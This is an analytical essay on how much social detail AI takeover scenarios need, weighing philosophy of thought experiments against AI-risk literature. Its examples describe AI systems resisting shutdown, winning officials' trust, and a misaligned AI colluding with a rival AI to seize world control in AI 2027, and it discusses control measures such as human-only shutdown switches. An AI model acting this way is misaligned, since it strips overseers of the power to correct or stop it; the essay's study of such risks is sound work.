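# How much social and institutional detail a catastrophe scenario needs

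## What a catastrophe scenario claims and what it takes for granted

A catastrophe scenario describes a series of events, leading from some starting point to a disaster, that its writer thinks could happen. Military planners and climate scientists write them, and over the past two decades a large literature has developed on scenarios in which artificial intelligence causes the disaster. Much of it concerns AI takeover, in which humans lose control over society's course to AI systems that they cannot remove. Some takeover scenarios fill a paragraph, while others, such as AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), run to many pages of dated events. The conclusion a writer draws from the story is the scenario's verdict, which is separate from the story itself. A verdict might be that the disaster is possible, that it is likely, or that governments should act to prevent it.

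A very short invented scenario is enough to show how much a verdict can rest on facts that nobody wrote down.

> A government hands its national payments network and the scheduling of its power stations to a single AI system. For two years the system does both jobs well. It then resists a planned shutdown and keeps running. Within months the country's people have lost control for good.

The story leaves out whether the operators notice that the shutdown failed or see a normal-looking screen and go home, and whether the authorities can run the power stations and clear payments by hand. The words "for good" rule out recovery, but the story includes no reason why it would be impossible. Readers supply these facts themselves, usually without realising it. For example, a grid engineer probably pictures a room full of manual switches, but someone who has spent a week locked out of a bank account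 probably doesn't.

There is a little evidence to guide this filling in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The same report cites a study of clinicians whose ability to spot tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. So operators might well miss a failed shutdown, and they might be out of practice when they took over. But neither study looked at a control room, and a 6% drop in skill is far smaller than the loss in a scenario where nobody in a country can run a power station by hand.

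### One story, three verdicts

Nothing in the payments story fixes what its writer wants readers to conclude from it.

The writer might want only a *possibility verdict*, the claim that the ending could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives Roy Sorensen's account of a kind of thought experiment that refutes a statement by showing that something it rules out can happen. Suppose a minister announces that no AI system could ever take a country away from the people who live in it. The payments story refutes her claim if at least one coherent version of it leads to the ending. The writer can choose the details of that version, such as no manual controls, a regulator with three staff, and no audits. Pointing out that the real grid has manual controls doesn't defend her general claim. It may defend the narrower claim that no AI system could take *this*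 country, which is probably the one she cares about.

A *probability verdict* is the claim that the ending is likely, to some degree that the writer states or implies. One convenient way of filling in the details isn't enough to support it. The writer has to weigh the other ways things could go, including those in which an engineer cuts the power on the first day. Evidence for one step in the story doesn't carry over to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that present AI systems do, in certain scenarios, use their limited abilities to undermine human control, and it treats this as evidence about component capabilities, not about full loss of control. On that reading, the finding gives some support to the step in which the system resists its shutdown, but the step in which a country permanently loses control needs separate evidence.

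A *policy verdict* is the claim that somebody should act because of the scenario. It can hold even if the scenario is unlikely, provided the loss would be large and the action would take little money or effort. It also needs premises that the payments story cannot establish, such as that the action would work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, uses a short takeover story to support a policy verdict. In the story, an AI system earns the trust of a company's executives by producing research breakthroughs, gathers resources and influence, and eventually overpowers humanity. The verdict is that the best time to intervene is before automated research greatly accelerates AI progress. The study acknowledges that how a system would attempt a takeover is very uncertain, and it lists several quite different routes.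 Its advice is the same for all of them because it depends on the early part of the story, inside the company, and hardly at all on how the system finally overpowers humanity.

A single piece of work can also reach different verdicts on possibility, difficulty and policy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes how his small team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three ways an AI system might try to cause human extinction. They concluded that extinction is not absurd, but that it would be very hard to bring about. They rejected shutting AI development down, while recommending investment in AI safety research and better pandemic surveillance.

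The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether one would try, so "very hard" does not by itself tell us how probable extinction is. The case against shutting AI down rests on a premise about how much people value its benefits, which the team could not have drawn from its extinction scenarios. Someone who accepted every step of the exercise but valued those benefits less could support a shutdown.

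### Which facts are missing

People who ask for "more detail" in a scenario can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean the *starting society*, the conditions in place before anything goes wrong, such as who owns and regulates the payments network, whether shops still take cash, and whether the law obliges power companies to keep manual controls. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise governments to concentrate on facts of this kind, including the setting in which an AI system works, the resources it can reach from there, and the permissions it holds. They argue that researchers still understand too little about how a system's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control, whereas an organisation can restrict permissions today. In the payments story, the government gave one system control of both the money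 and the electricity, and that decision caused much of the damage before the system had resisted anything.

They may instead mean the *social response*, which is what people, firms and governments do once the danger starts to show. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lays out the usual steps: people detect and verify the problem, the authorities contain the system and then remove the threat, and society recovers. The payments story could change course at any of these steps. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. For a system that works against its operators, he recommends measures that escalate, at the extreme, to shutting down power supplies. The invented system resists, so the escalating measures apply. Shutting down power would be unusually painful here, because it would black out the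 country while the government was trying to restore its electricity.

It is unclear whether a cabinet would do that in the first week. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to authorise drastic steps more readily when they know that the harm will be manageable. If so, the response again depends on the starting society, including its food stocks and backup generators. That seems right, but his framework excludes detection and verification, which may well be the steps that fail in the payments story.

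The last kind of detail is the *capacity to recover*, meaning what people still have afterwards and whether they can use it to regain control. Gruetzemacher's main distinction is between scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly and scenarios in which it is impossible, and he argues that engineering can move a scenario from the second group to the first. One of his examples is a physical shutdown mechanism for energy infrastructure that only humans can operate. Adding that mechanism to the payments story makes "for good" much harder to defend, even if the AI system stays the same. He proposes such mechanisms but reports no test of one against a capable adversary.

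Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki give recovery a place in the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write *C* for a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI brings about and *E* for a permanent existential ending of any kind. Let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids every such ending, given that the catastrophe happens. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

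This is only the multiplication rule plus a term for the remaining cases. It doesn't assume that the causes are independent, and they give no numbers for it. Writers often argue that the disaster is likely, which supports a high *P(C)*, and then treat *P(C)* as the probability of a permanent ending. In this formula, that means setting *Q* to zero, which assumes that nobody ever recovers. The second term covers endings that happen without a catastrophe, and the payments story may belong there, since it doesn't mention a catastrophe.

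The phrase "loss of control" can hide the same assumption. Stix and colleagues compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the 2025 Singapore Consensus required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Under the Singapore wording, calling the payments story a loss-of-control scenario already assumes that there is no clear path to recovery.

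### Three endings

"Lost control for good" is also vague about what has happened to the people. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a form with little or no value. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the first two, as extinction and irreversible collapse, but replace the third with permanent disempowerment, which could coexist with material comfort. The difference matters for the payments story because a country whose people live well under a system they can't remove easily fits disempowerment, but fits Ord's third category only with a further argument about what makes a future worth having. Philosophers also haven't settled on a general definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, some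 based on lost expected value and others on lost potential.

*Extinction* means that no humans are left alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in every environment where people live, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He adds that an AI system would have to operate without human support, because it would need to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. The payments story shows none of this. A scenario that did would need a lot of detail about physical reach and isolated communities, and perhaps little about who regulates payments.

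*Irreversible collapse* leaves people alive but permanently removes the capacity to sustain a viable civilization, so a scenario of this kind needs to explain why the survivors never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that neither widespread infrastructure failure nor a failure to recover by a particular date establishes a permanent ending. Recovery also wouldn't have to restore present institutions. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gives an example that combines the fall of civilization with a ruined environment, which is at least a reason why the loss might last. The invented country has no such obstacle, and it has neighbours with working power stations.

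*Permanent disempowerment* requires no deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes people who can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. It observes that economies and states have always relied on people, and that this reliance gave people some influence and meant that systems failing to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The payments story can therefore end in disempowerment only if it explains why the system no longer needs the engineers who maintain the turbines or the people whose money it moves. It must also explain what happened to every realistic means of taking authority back, from the courts to a rival payments network.

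Even if one country loses control, humanity as a whole may not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having no single seat of authority and attributes its resilience to its many parts tending not to fail together. It also describes loss of control at that scale as often a slow build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them sensible at the time.

The choice of ending therefore changes how much a scenario must say about society. A writer can argue for extinction largely on physical grounds, though the response of the people under threat still matters. Disempowerment is itself a fact about institutions, so most of that ending is missing if the writer leaves them out. Stix and colleagues excluded disempowerment from their study because they found it too uncertain.

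### The question

How much does a scenario need to contain about governments, firms and the public before anyone should accept its verdict?

Writers on AI have given three main answers to the question of how much social detail a catastrophe scenario needs. Some argue that the scenarios leave out the society that would respond, which weakens their conclusions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that two prominent accounts of gradual catastrophe show a society sliding into it "without meaningful opposition". Others argue that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details, because almost every path leads to the same ending once AI systems are capable enough. A third group argues that the way to test the conclusion is to write the events out, institution by institution. An older demand underlies all three answers. Philosophers who distrusted thought experiments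 held that anyone who imagines a strange event must also describe the world in which it happens, or nobody can tell what follows from it.

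## The view that a thought experiment needs its background described

In *Real People* (1988), a book about what makes someone the same person over time, the Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes made the fullest case for describing a thought experiment's background. Philosophers who work on that problem often imagine surgeons moving brains between bodies, or people dividing in two, and ask whether the person who wakes up afterwards is the one who went to sleep. Wilkes thought that most of these cases prove nothing, because the philosophers never describe the world in which such things happen.

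Her argument starts from the idea that a thought experiment must follow the same rules as a real experiment. In a thought experiment, as she defines it, we imagine a world like ours in all relevant respects except for one strange event, and then work out what we would say if we lived there. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017), an article on her criticisms, explains that the experimenter needs a definite aim, and has to isolate the variable being studied and hold the background conditions steady, as they are in our own world, so that nothing else affects the result.

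Suppose a philosopher wants to know whether survival depends on *psychological continuity*, the chain of memories, beliefs and character traits that links someone to her earlier self. He should describe a case in which that chain breaks but everything else that could matter stays the same. If readers then change their minds about whether the person survived, the broken chain is the reason. But if he doesn't describe the society she lives in, readers may be responding to some difference in that society instead, without him or them knowing it.

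### People who split like amoebae

One of Wilkes's main targets is a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people divide in two like amoebae. One woman goes to bed and two wake up, each with her memories. They can't both be identical to her, since they are two different people, yet it seems odd to say she has died. Parfit used cases like this to argue that survival matters more than identity.

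Wilkes wanted to know what readers were picturing when they imagined people splitting. She asked how often it happens, whether people can predict or prevent it, how marriage works, what universities do if they double in size every few weeks, and whether pregnant women are forbidden to split. She called the entire background incomprehensible.

Property and criminal law raise similar questions. If the woman owned a house, her two successors might own half each, or the law might give it to whichever woke first. If she committed a burglary the day before, a court has to decide whether to jail both. A society that had dealt with such cases for centuries would have rules for them, and probably its own terms. It might have no expression that works the way our "same person" does.

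Wilkes questions appeals to "what we would say" by asking who "we" are in the imagined world. If one person split last night and nobody had ever done it before, "we" are people like us who have had a shock. But if everybody splits every spring, "we" keep track of one another in a quite different way, and a reader has little idea what such people would say.

Readers answer anyway, and they often disagree. Wilkes attributed the disagreement to the missing background, while other critics thought it was reason enough to give up on such cases. She compared these readers to readers of fiction, who fill in whatever the author leaves open in the way that seems right to them. So two people who disagree about the split woman may have the same idea of what a person is but have pictured different societies. The grid engineer and the locked-out bank customer could disagree about the payments story for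 the same reason.

### Why more description may not be enough

Wilkes thought that adding a few pages of background wouldn't rescue cases like the amoeba people, because facts about living things depend on one another and nobody can change one of them alone. She compared such cases to an iron bar floating on water. The bar is easy to picture, but an object floats on water only if its specific gravity is below 1, and iron's is between 7.3 and 7.8. Anyone who pictures the floating bar has either pictured something other than iron or forgotten the fact that rules it out. Similarly, she thought that creatures that could split would have such a different biology that they wouldn't be human beings, and the case was meant to teach us about human beings.

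She presented the result as a dilemma. If we imagine the fantastic event in the world as we know it, it is impossible, and if we imagine it against some quite different background, "we do not know what we would want to say about anything". She advised philosophers of personal identity to use real scientific cases instead, and held that a reliable thought experiment must not contradict current scientific theory. She also suspected some bad faith in the use of surgeons and scanners, which give a story an air of scientific support even though a writer who is avoiding only logical contradictions could just as well borrow from Tolkien.

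The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ban on thought experiments that break scientific laws highly implausible, and it gives a good counterexample. We can learn a lot by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The more modest claim that an impossibility matters for some questions but not others still holds. Imagining a person who travels at the speed of light may do no harm in a question about particle physics, but it would ruin a question about what people can survive.

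Most catastrophe scenarios don't need to break a law of nature. A government could hand its payments and power stations to one AI system next year, and the people affected would still use words as we do and want much the same things. The dilemma is therefore much weaker for these scenarios. But Wilkes's remark about facts depending on one another also applies to institutions. If the power stations have no manual controls, somebody gave permission to remove them, and the engineers who knew how to use them have retired or found other work. A reader who deletes the controls and leaves the rest of the country as it is today has pictured something a little like the floating bar. The likeness is limited because institutions fit together loosely, and odd combinations can last for years in real countries.

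Scenarios set long after machines have taken over most paid work are closer to the case of the people who split like amoebas, because it's hard to know what voters in those scenarios would be angry about.

Jerry Fodor's *On Knowing What We Would Say* (1964) also questioned the habit of treating a fluent speaker's sense of "what we would say" as evidence about a word's meaning. How we use a word depends partly on what we believe about the world, so when an imagined case overturns those beliefs, fluency may no longer be enough to predict what we would say. Suppose a chemist in 1850, who understood "atom" to mean something indivisible, had been asked what he would say if atoms turned out to have parts. His command of the word wouldn't have told him whether to answer "then there are no atoms" or "then atoms have parts". Chemists eventually settled on the second, after learning a good deal more.

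Jonathan Dancy's *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985) questions the use of imaginary cases in moral argument. An imaginary case contains only what its author put there, whereas a real situation always contains more than anyone has noticed so far, and people can go back and look. This matters a great deal to Dancy because he thinks a consideration can count in favour of an act in one situation and count for nothing, or against it, in another. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if the other person got it out of you by lying. A verdict on a thinly described case may therefore fail in a real one that has the same features plus a few more. The payments story is thin in this way because it omits whether the operators noticed that the shutdown had failed, and nobody can check since the control room is invented.

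### Beck's defence of short cases

Simon Beck replies most directly to Wilkes in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, where he defends a case that Eric Olson described. You are dying of cancer, but your cerebrum, the part of the brain that carries your memories and character, is healthy. A surgeon offers to move it into the head of an accident victim whose own cerebrum is beyond repair. Most people think that you would survive the operation in a new body. Even Olson finds this answer attractive, although he holds the rival theory that a person is a living organism and stays behind with the old body.

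Beck thinks that people who want more detail have made two mistakes. The first is about whose concept of a person the story tests. It is meant to test *our* concept, which we can apply to people who use a different one. The second is to ask how universities would cope if all their students split. That makes no difference to whether we can make sense of one person splitting under very special circumstances.

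Beck supports this with a case of his own. A hospital moves a woman's cerebrum into another body and keeps her old body alive in a vegetative state. Everyone in her society regards the old body as her. They ignore the individual with her cerebrum, who keeps coming to the hospital and begging them to take notice, and eventually obtain a restraining order. Beck expects readers to find this monstrous and conclude that the whole society has got a fact wrong. If he is right about readers, they can apply their own concept against the unanimous opinion of the people in the story, so Wilkes's question about who "we" are has an easy answer. Beck describes a good deal of the society, including the restraining order, because the theory he is attacking makes survival depend on how other people treat you.

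The second mistake is about what such a story can establish. Beck agrees that a transplant case can't show that a theory of identity is correct, but it can show that one is wrong by describing a person who survives without something the theory requires. The conditions for this can be "as minimal as you like". Bernard Williams had complained that brain-swap stories are suspiciously neat. He called the neatness "the product of the will of the experimenter", who could have gone on to make two people with the same memories and left readers with no answer about identity. Beck replies that someone who wants only a counterexample may make the case as neat as they please.

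Extra detail can also assume the conclusion it is meant to support. Sydney Shoemaker imagined a society in which changing bodies is as routine as having one's teeth cleaned, and all social practices assume that the person survives the change. Shoemaker thought that this made survival more plausible, but Beck notes that opponents might well object, since the description comes close to supplying that answer. A catastrophe scenario can have the same problem. If the ending depends on the public's failure to react, a social detail such as "the public barely reacted" assumes what a critic would dispute.

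*Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* answers that Beck has misread Wilkes on the first point. Wilkes wanted the background described so that readers could tell which variable had produced their judgement, and had no interest in how the amoeba people use the word "person". That seems a fair account of her aim, and the article concedes that her wording invited the misreading. But it does little to support her questions about universities, because a writer can keep the universities as they are with a single clause specifying that one person splits, once. Her biological objection still stands.

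Beck's first reply can't help an author who wants to judge how probable a catastrophe scenario is. The reply works because the behaviour of the people in his story is beside the point. Whether we would come to think like them, he writes, is a sociological or psychological issue and not the conceptual one. In a catastrophe scenario, the sociological issue is a large part of what decides whether a country loses control for good. Beck's second reply can still be used by an author who only wants to refute the minister's "no AI system could ever" claim.

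### Outlandishness and abstraction

In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster examines two reasons for keeping far-fetched cases out of ethics. One is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. The other is that our intuitions may be unreliable in situations so far from anything we have met. He doesn't think these reasons justify a general ban, though the second is a reason for caution. On this approach, an outlandish case is a problem only if its strangeness interferes with the judgement we are supposed to make about it. A ray gun that kills instantly may be no harder to think about than an ordinary gun, but a species that reproduces by splitting is much harder, as Wilkes's questions show.

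Defenders of short cases also argue that leaving things out is how a thought experiment isolates anything. Furman, in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*, credits thought experiments with removing details that might distract a philosopher from the principle under investigation. Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, use the same idea to deny that novels are thought experiments. They argue that a novel contains the variables a successful experiment has to keep out, and they cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's judgements. Wilkes and her opponents both want to isolate a variable, but she would describe everything else and hold it fixed, while they would leave it out.

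Furman adds that simplifying a case can remove relevant information by accident. Physicists take this risk when they ignore air resistance to study falling bodies, but they know roughly how to correct for it. Nobody has an equation that corrects for leaving regulators out of a takeover scenario. An author who leaves them out learns something about an AI system without regulators, and it may be very hard to work out how much the result would change if they were included.

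The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the middle position that a thought experiment improves as its scenario becomes more detailed "in the relevant aspects". That sounds right, but it doesn't settle which aspects are relevant. Wilkes had anticipated this problem. She thought that science could help to decide which conditions matter when a concept picks out a natural kind, as "water" does, but she doubted that the question always had an answer for concepts such as "person". Her doubt may also apply to "losing control of a country", which doesn't look like a natural kind either.

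### How readers fill in a short story

Philosophers have studied filling in most closely through a family of cases that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, when he attacked the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Jonathan Ichikawa gives a typical example. At 8:28 somebody looks at a clock that stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier, and she concludes that it is 8:28. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people would deny that she knows the time, so there is more to knowledge than justified true belief.

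It is surprisingly hard to spell out this piece of reasoning. Let *G* mean that somebody is in the situation the story describes, and let *N* mean that she has a justified true belief without knowledge. Everyone in the debate agrees that *G* is possible. The obvious next premise is that any case of *G* must be a case of *N*:

$$\Box(G \rightarrow N)$$

The box means "necessarily". Timothy Williamson pointed out in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that a premise of this kind is false, because the text allows versions that the author never intended. Perhaps the woman already knew that the clock had stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier, in which case she does know the time. Or perhaps a colleague had warned her that the clock was broken and she ignored him, so her belief isn't justified. An author can add a sentence to block each version, but Williamson thinks there are too many for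 anyone to block them all.

If Williamson is right, a demand for a complete background cannot be met even for a story about a clock. He instead uses a weaker premise, the counterfactual that if somebody were in the situation described, she would have a justified true belief without knowledge.

$$G \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} N$$

Philosophers usually test such a claim by considering only the situations that fit the description and otherwise differ least from the actual world. This normally excludes versions with peculiar extra facts. The author can keep the story short because unstated details are assumed to match the actual world as closely as the description allows.

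Awkwardly, this means that the counterfactual can be false because of a stranger whom neither author nor reader has heard of. Suppose that someone who knew a clock had stopped really did look at it at 8:28 this morning. The nearest case that fits the text is then an unintended one. Williamson suggests that context may sometimes exclude such people. Where it doesn't, he accepts the result and says the author should repair the example. He compares it to answering "every man in the room is wearing a tie" with "Dave isn't", after mistaking someone else for Dave. The reply is false, even though there really is a man without a tie.

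Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis, in *Thought-Experiment Intuitions and Truth in Fiction* (2009), thought that the stranger should make no difference. They distinguish the text from the story, which includes details that readers fill in as they do with fiction. A reader of a detective novel assumes that the detective has a liver, although the author never mentions one, and a reader of the clock case likewise assumes that the woman has no inside information about the clock. Every case that fits the story is then a case of justified true belief without knowledge, so the original premise is true after all.

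The drawback is that a story must be very detailed to exclude every unintended version, and readers may fill in the missing details differently. Two people who have read the same three sentences might then be considering different thought experiments without knowing it, which is Wilkes's complaint. This is a minor problem for the clock case, because competent readers fill in the gaps in much the same way. We have less reason to expect this of the payments story, because readers disagree about how regulators and power companies behave.

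Anna-Sara Malmgren offered a reading that avoids most of this in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements* (2011). On her view the reader judges only that somebody *could* be in the situation described and have a justified true belief without knowledge:

$$\Diamond(G \wedge N)$$

The diamond means "possibly". One possible case is enough, and the unintended versions can be as numerous as they like.

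Joachim Horvath objected in 2015 that a person could accept this claim for reasons unrelated to the clock. She might think the situation possible and have a separate reason to believe that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Malmgren considers a related worry with the example of a burglary. "Someone broke in last night" doesn't by itself support "someone broke in last night and stole all the silver", but it does if you also know that the silver was within easy reach and that any burglar would want it. One might reply that the inference then depends on a conditional, "if someone broke in, they would steal the silver", which Malmgren has left out of her account of the reasoning.

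### What each reading demands of a scenario

In the payments story, *G* is the text up to the last sentence and *N* is the permanent loss of control. The strict reading requires every way of filling in the text to lead to that ending, so a version in which one engineer has a manual switch is a counterexample. On Williamson's reading, the ending has to follow in the version closest to the actual world, so an author with a particular country in mind needs to know a lot about it, including whether its power stations have manual controls. On Malmgren's reading, one coherent version is enough, as it was for refuting the minister.

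Judging whether a scenario is possible therefore requires much less detail, but it still requires some, because a counterpart of Horvath's objection applies here. A version in which an earthquake happens to destroy every control room in the country would combine the handover with the loss of control, but we would learn nothing about AI from it. The ending has to come about *through* the events in the story, so the author must describe the links.

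The version also has to be coherent. Rachel Cooper's *Thought experiments* (2005) describes how a reader could check this. In a thought experiment, we answer a series of "what if" questions and adjust our picture of the world to fit the answers. The scenario is possible if we can make every adjustment and still have a consistent model, and impossible if we run into a contradiction. Suppose that in one version of the payments story the AI system defeats the government by switching off every power station for a year, while running on computers that draw their electricity from the same power stations. A reader could miss the contradiction if the story didn't mention where the computers get their power. We can judge whether a scenario is possible without a description of the courts and the newspapers, but we need detail wherever a contradiction like this could go unnoticed.

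Rival versions of a story show the same difference between "would" and "could". The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, so it looks as if the physical facts aren't all the facts. Daniel Dennett retold the story with a bright blue banana. His Mary immediately objects that someone is tricking her, because she can use her complete physical knowledge to work out that the colour is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of retelling to a defence lawyer's story, which needs to be only plausible enough to raise a doubt. A critic of the payments story could write a version in which an engineer cuts the power within the hour. If that version fits the text as well as the original does, it casts doubt on the claim that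 the country *would* lose control, but not on the claim that it *could*.

A probability verdict needs something that none of the three readings supplies, because it has to take account of many versions at once and give each its weight. Let *S* be the text of the scenario without its ending, let *E* be the ending, and let the *F*s be the different ways of filling in the text, chosen so that exactly one of them is true. Then

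$$P(E \mid S) = \sum_i P(F_i \mid S)\,P(E \mid S, F_i)$$

Suppose a scenario has just two versions, with invented numbers. There is an 80% chance that the operators notice the failed shutdown, in which case the country has a 1% chance of losing control for good. There is a 20% chance that they miss it, in which case the chance of losing control for good is 30%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 7%. A reader who pictures only alert operators will answer 1%, and a reader who pictures only inattentive ones will answer 30%. Each has probably not noticed that there is another version.

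Adding detail doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If an author writes that the operators missed the failed shutdown, the two readers will agree on 30%. But the new sentence gives no evidence about whether operators would miss it, so the probability of that is still 20%.

### Sound inside the story, and outside it

In *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), James Wilson describes this problem with two terms from the design of real experiments. A drug trial has *internal validity* if the drug caused the difference between the groups in the trial. It has *external validity* if the result also holds for patients outside the trial. Researchers could run a faultless trial on healthy 20-year-old men and still learn little about how the drug affects 80-year-old women. Wilson argues that thought experiments in ethics are subject to both tests, and that a case can pass the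 first and fail the second.

Judith Thomson's violinist is a good test of this view. Music lovers break into your home while you sleep and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson concludes that you may disconnect yourself, even though the violinist is innocent and has a right to life. Many people find this persuasive within the story. It separates a right to life from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, and that distinction applies readily to abortion. A broader conclusion, that abortion is permissible in general, is harder to support. You did nothing to cause the violinist's predicament and he is a stranger to you, so anyone who thinks these facts explain why you may disconnect yourself will doubt that the same holds for every pregnancy.

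The payments story can pass the first test once its author adds the convenient details that refuted the minister, such as the regulator with three staff. But each added detail makes the invented country less like some real ones. Someone whose country keeps manual controls at every power station can accept the whole story and still reasonably ask how it applies to her country. The author would have to answer that the controls would not change the ending, or that her country is likely to remove them.

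A story may support a policy verdict even if only part of it matches the real world. The advice in *AI Emergency Preparedness* depended mostly on the early part of its takeover story, so that part has to portray AI companies realistically for the advice to be any good. The rest can be quite unrealistic, as long as some route to the same ending is realistic enough to be worth preventing.

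## The view that AI takeover scenarios leave out the society that would respond

Critics of AI takeover scenarios complain that the writers describe the AI system at length but say almost nothing about the governments, firms and rival machines that would get in its way. Wilkes similarly complained that philosophers who imagined people splitting like amoebae never described the society in which this happened.

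The broadest evidence for this comes from *AI going rogue?*, a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for publications on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, and found 233, including 45 duplicates. After removing the duplicates and reading the abstracts, they kept 110. At least two of them then read each of these against a shared coding sheet. They dropped another 29 that didn't meet their criteria, leaving 81.

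They asked how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk, how they handle timing and probability, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions they describe on the way to an AI system nobody controls. They found that almost none of the papers describes any such conditions. The papers mostly treat AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing, and don't discuss who pays for the chips or owns the data centres. None of them starts from a trade war over chips, a financial bubble or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands.

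Bareis and colleagues single out three exceptions. David Thorstad argues that any route to better AI eventually runs into resource constraints and physical limits on shrinking transistors. Leggett compares runaway AI to the corporate market, a machine that already steers people in pursuit of a return on capital. Singler studies how stories of an AI apocalypse change the way people see themselves. All three criticize the usual story, so hardly anyone in the sample who argued for the danger supplied the social background.

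"Almost none" is a judgement, and the review gives no count, though its list of papers is public and someone else could count them. The conditions it looked for also have more to do with how AI becomes dangerous (money, chips, data, the political climate) than with what people do once the danger shows, so a paper could describe those conditions in detail and still leave out the social response.

They also did not sort the papers by conclusion. An author who claims only that a takeover is possible needs little background, for the reasons given in the stopped clock example. But one paper in the sample argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and an argument for a claim that strong has to account for how society would respond.

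The sample also misses the scenarios most likely to describe institutions. Bareis and colleagues ran their search on 27 September 2024, about six months before AI 2027 came out, and included only work indexed in the two databases. They chose this limit to see what passes peer review, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They also argue that AI takeover is closer to a "wishful worry" than to a plausible future that policymakers should prioritise, and that attention should move to the harms of present systems. Reviewers with the opposite view might have applied a looser standard for what counts as describing a condition.

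### From "if" to "then"

Part of their case comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's work on nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a kind of argument that begins with a technology someone might develop one day and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. Along the way, the reader stops treating the technology as only a possibility. Nordmann calls this a "foreshortening of the conditional".

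His clearest example is about ageing. It is fair to say that if we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing people. But some enthusiasts went on to treat anyone who questioned the research as complicit in deaths today, however unlikely it was to succeed.

The mistake is easy to see in symbols. Let *A* be the arrival of the technology and *B* the consequence.

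$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

An argument about what a superintelligent AI system would do to us is about the probability of takeover if somebody builds one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of anybody building such a system this century, and an 80% chance that it would take over if built. The probability of both is 8%. A reader who assumes the system will be built will come away with 80%.

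Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. That warning is also conditional, but it made people ask whether warming would continue and whether they could stop it. He thinks whether the "if" comes true depends on the answers to these questions about the present, and that foreshortening partly means skipping them. He criticises a newspaper article on human enhancement for presenting future technology as an irresistible force of nature, when investment and adoption determine what arrives. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, find much the same habit in speculative writing about artificial general intelligence, which treats human institutions as dross that the new technology will dissolve.

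None of this applies to a writer who remembers the "if" and multiplies by its probability. An 8% chance of losing control of civilization would justify a great deal of effort. Nordmann would probably answer that ethical concern is scarce, and that concern for remote futures leaves less for technologies already changing our lives. That is true, but we can't direct our concern well without some estimate of *P(A)*, and assuming it is zero is no better than assuming it is one.

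### How AI 2027 ends

AI 2027 is harder for these critics to fault than the average journal paper, because it describes many institutions. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2027 OpenBrain's AI systems overtake its human researchers, and each generation helps build the next. The staff then find signs that their best system is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

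In the "race" ending, they carry on because they fear China will catch up, and they convince themselves that they have fixed the problem. The next system, Agent-5, wins the trust of the company and the US government. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned. The American and Chinese systems make a deal, and their joint successor, Consensus-1, ends up in control of the world.

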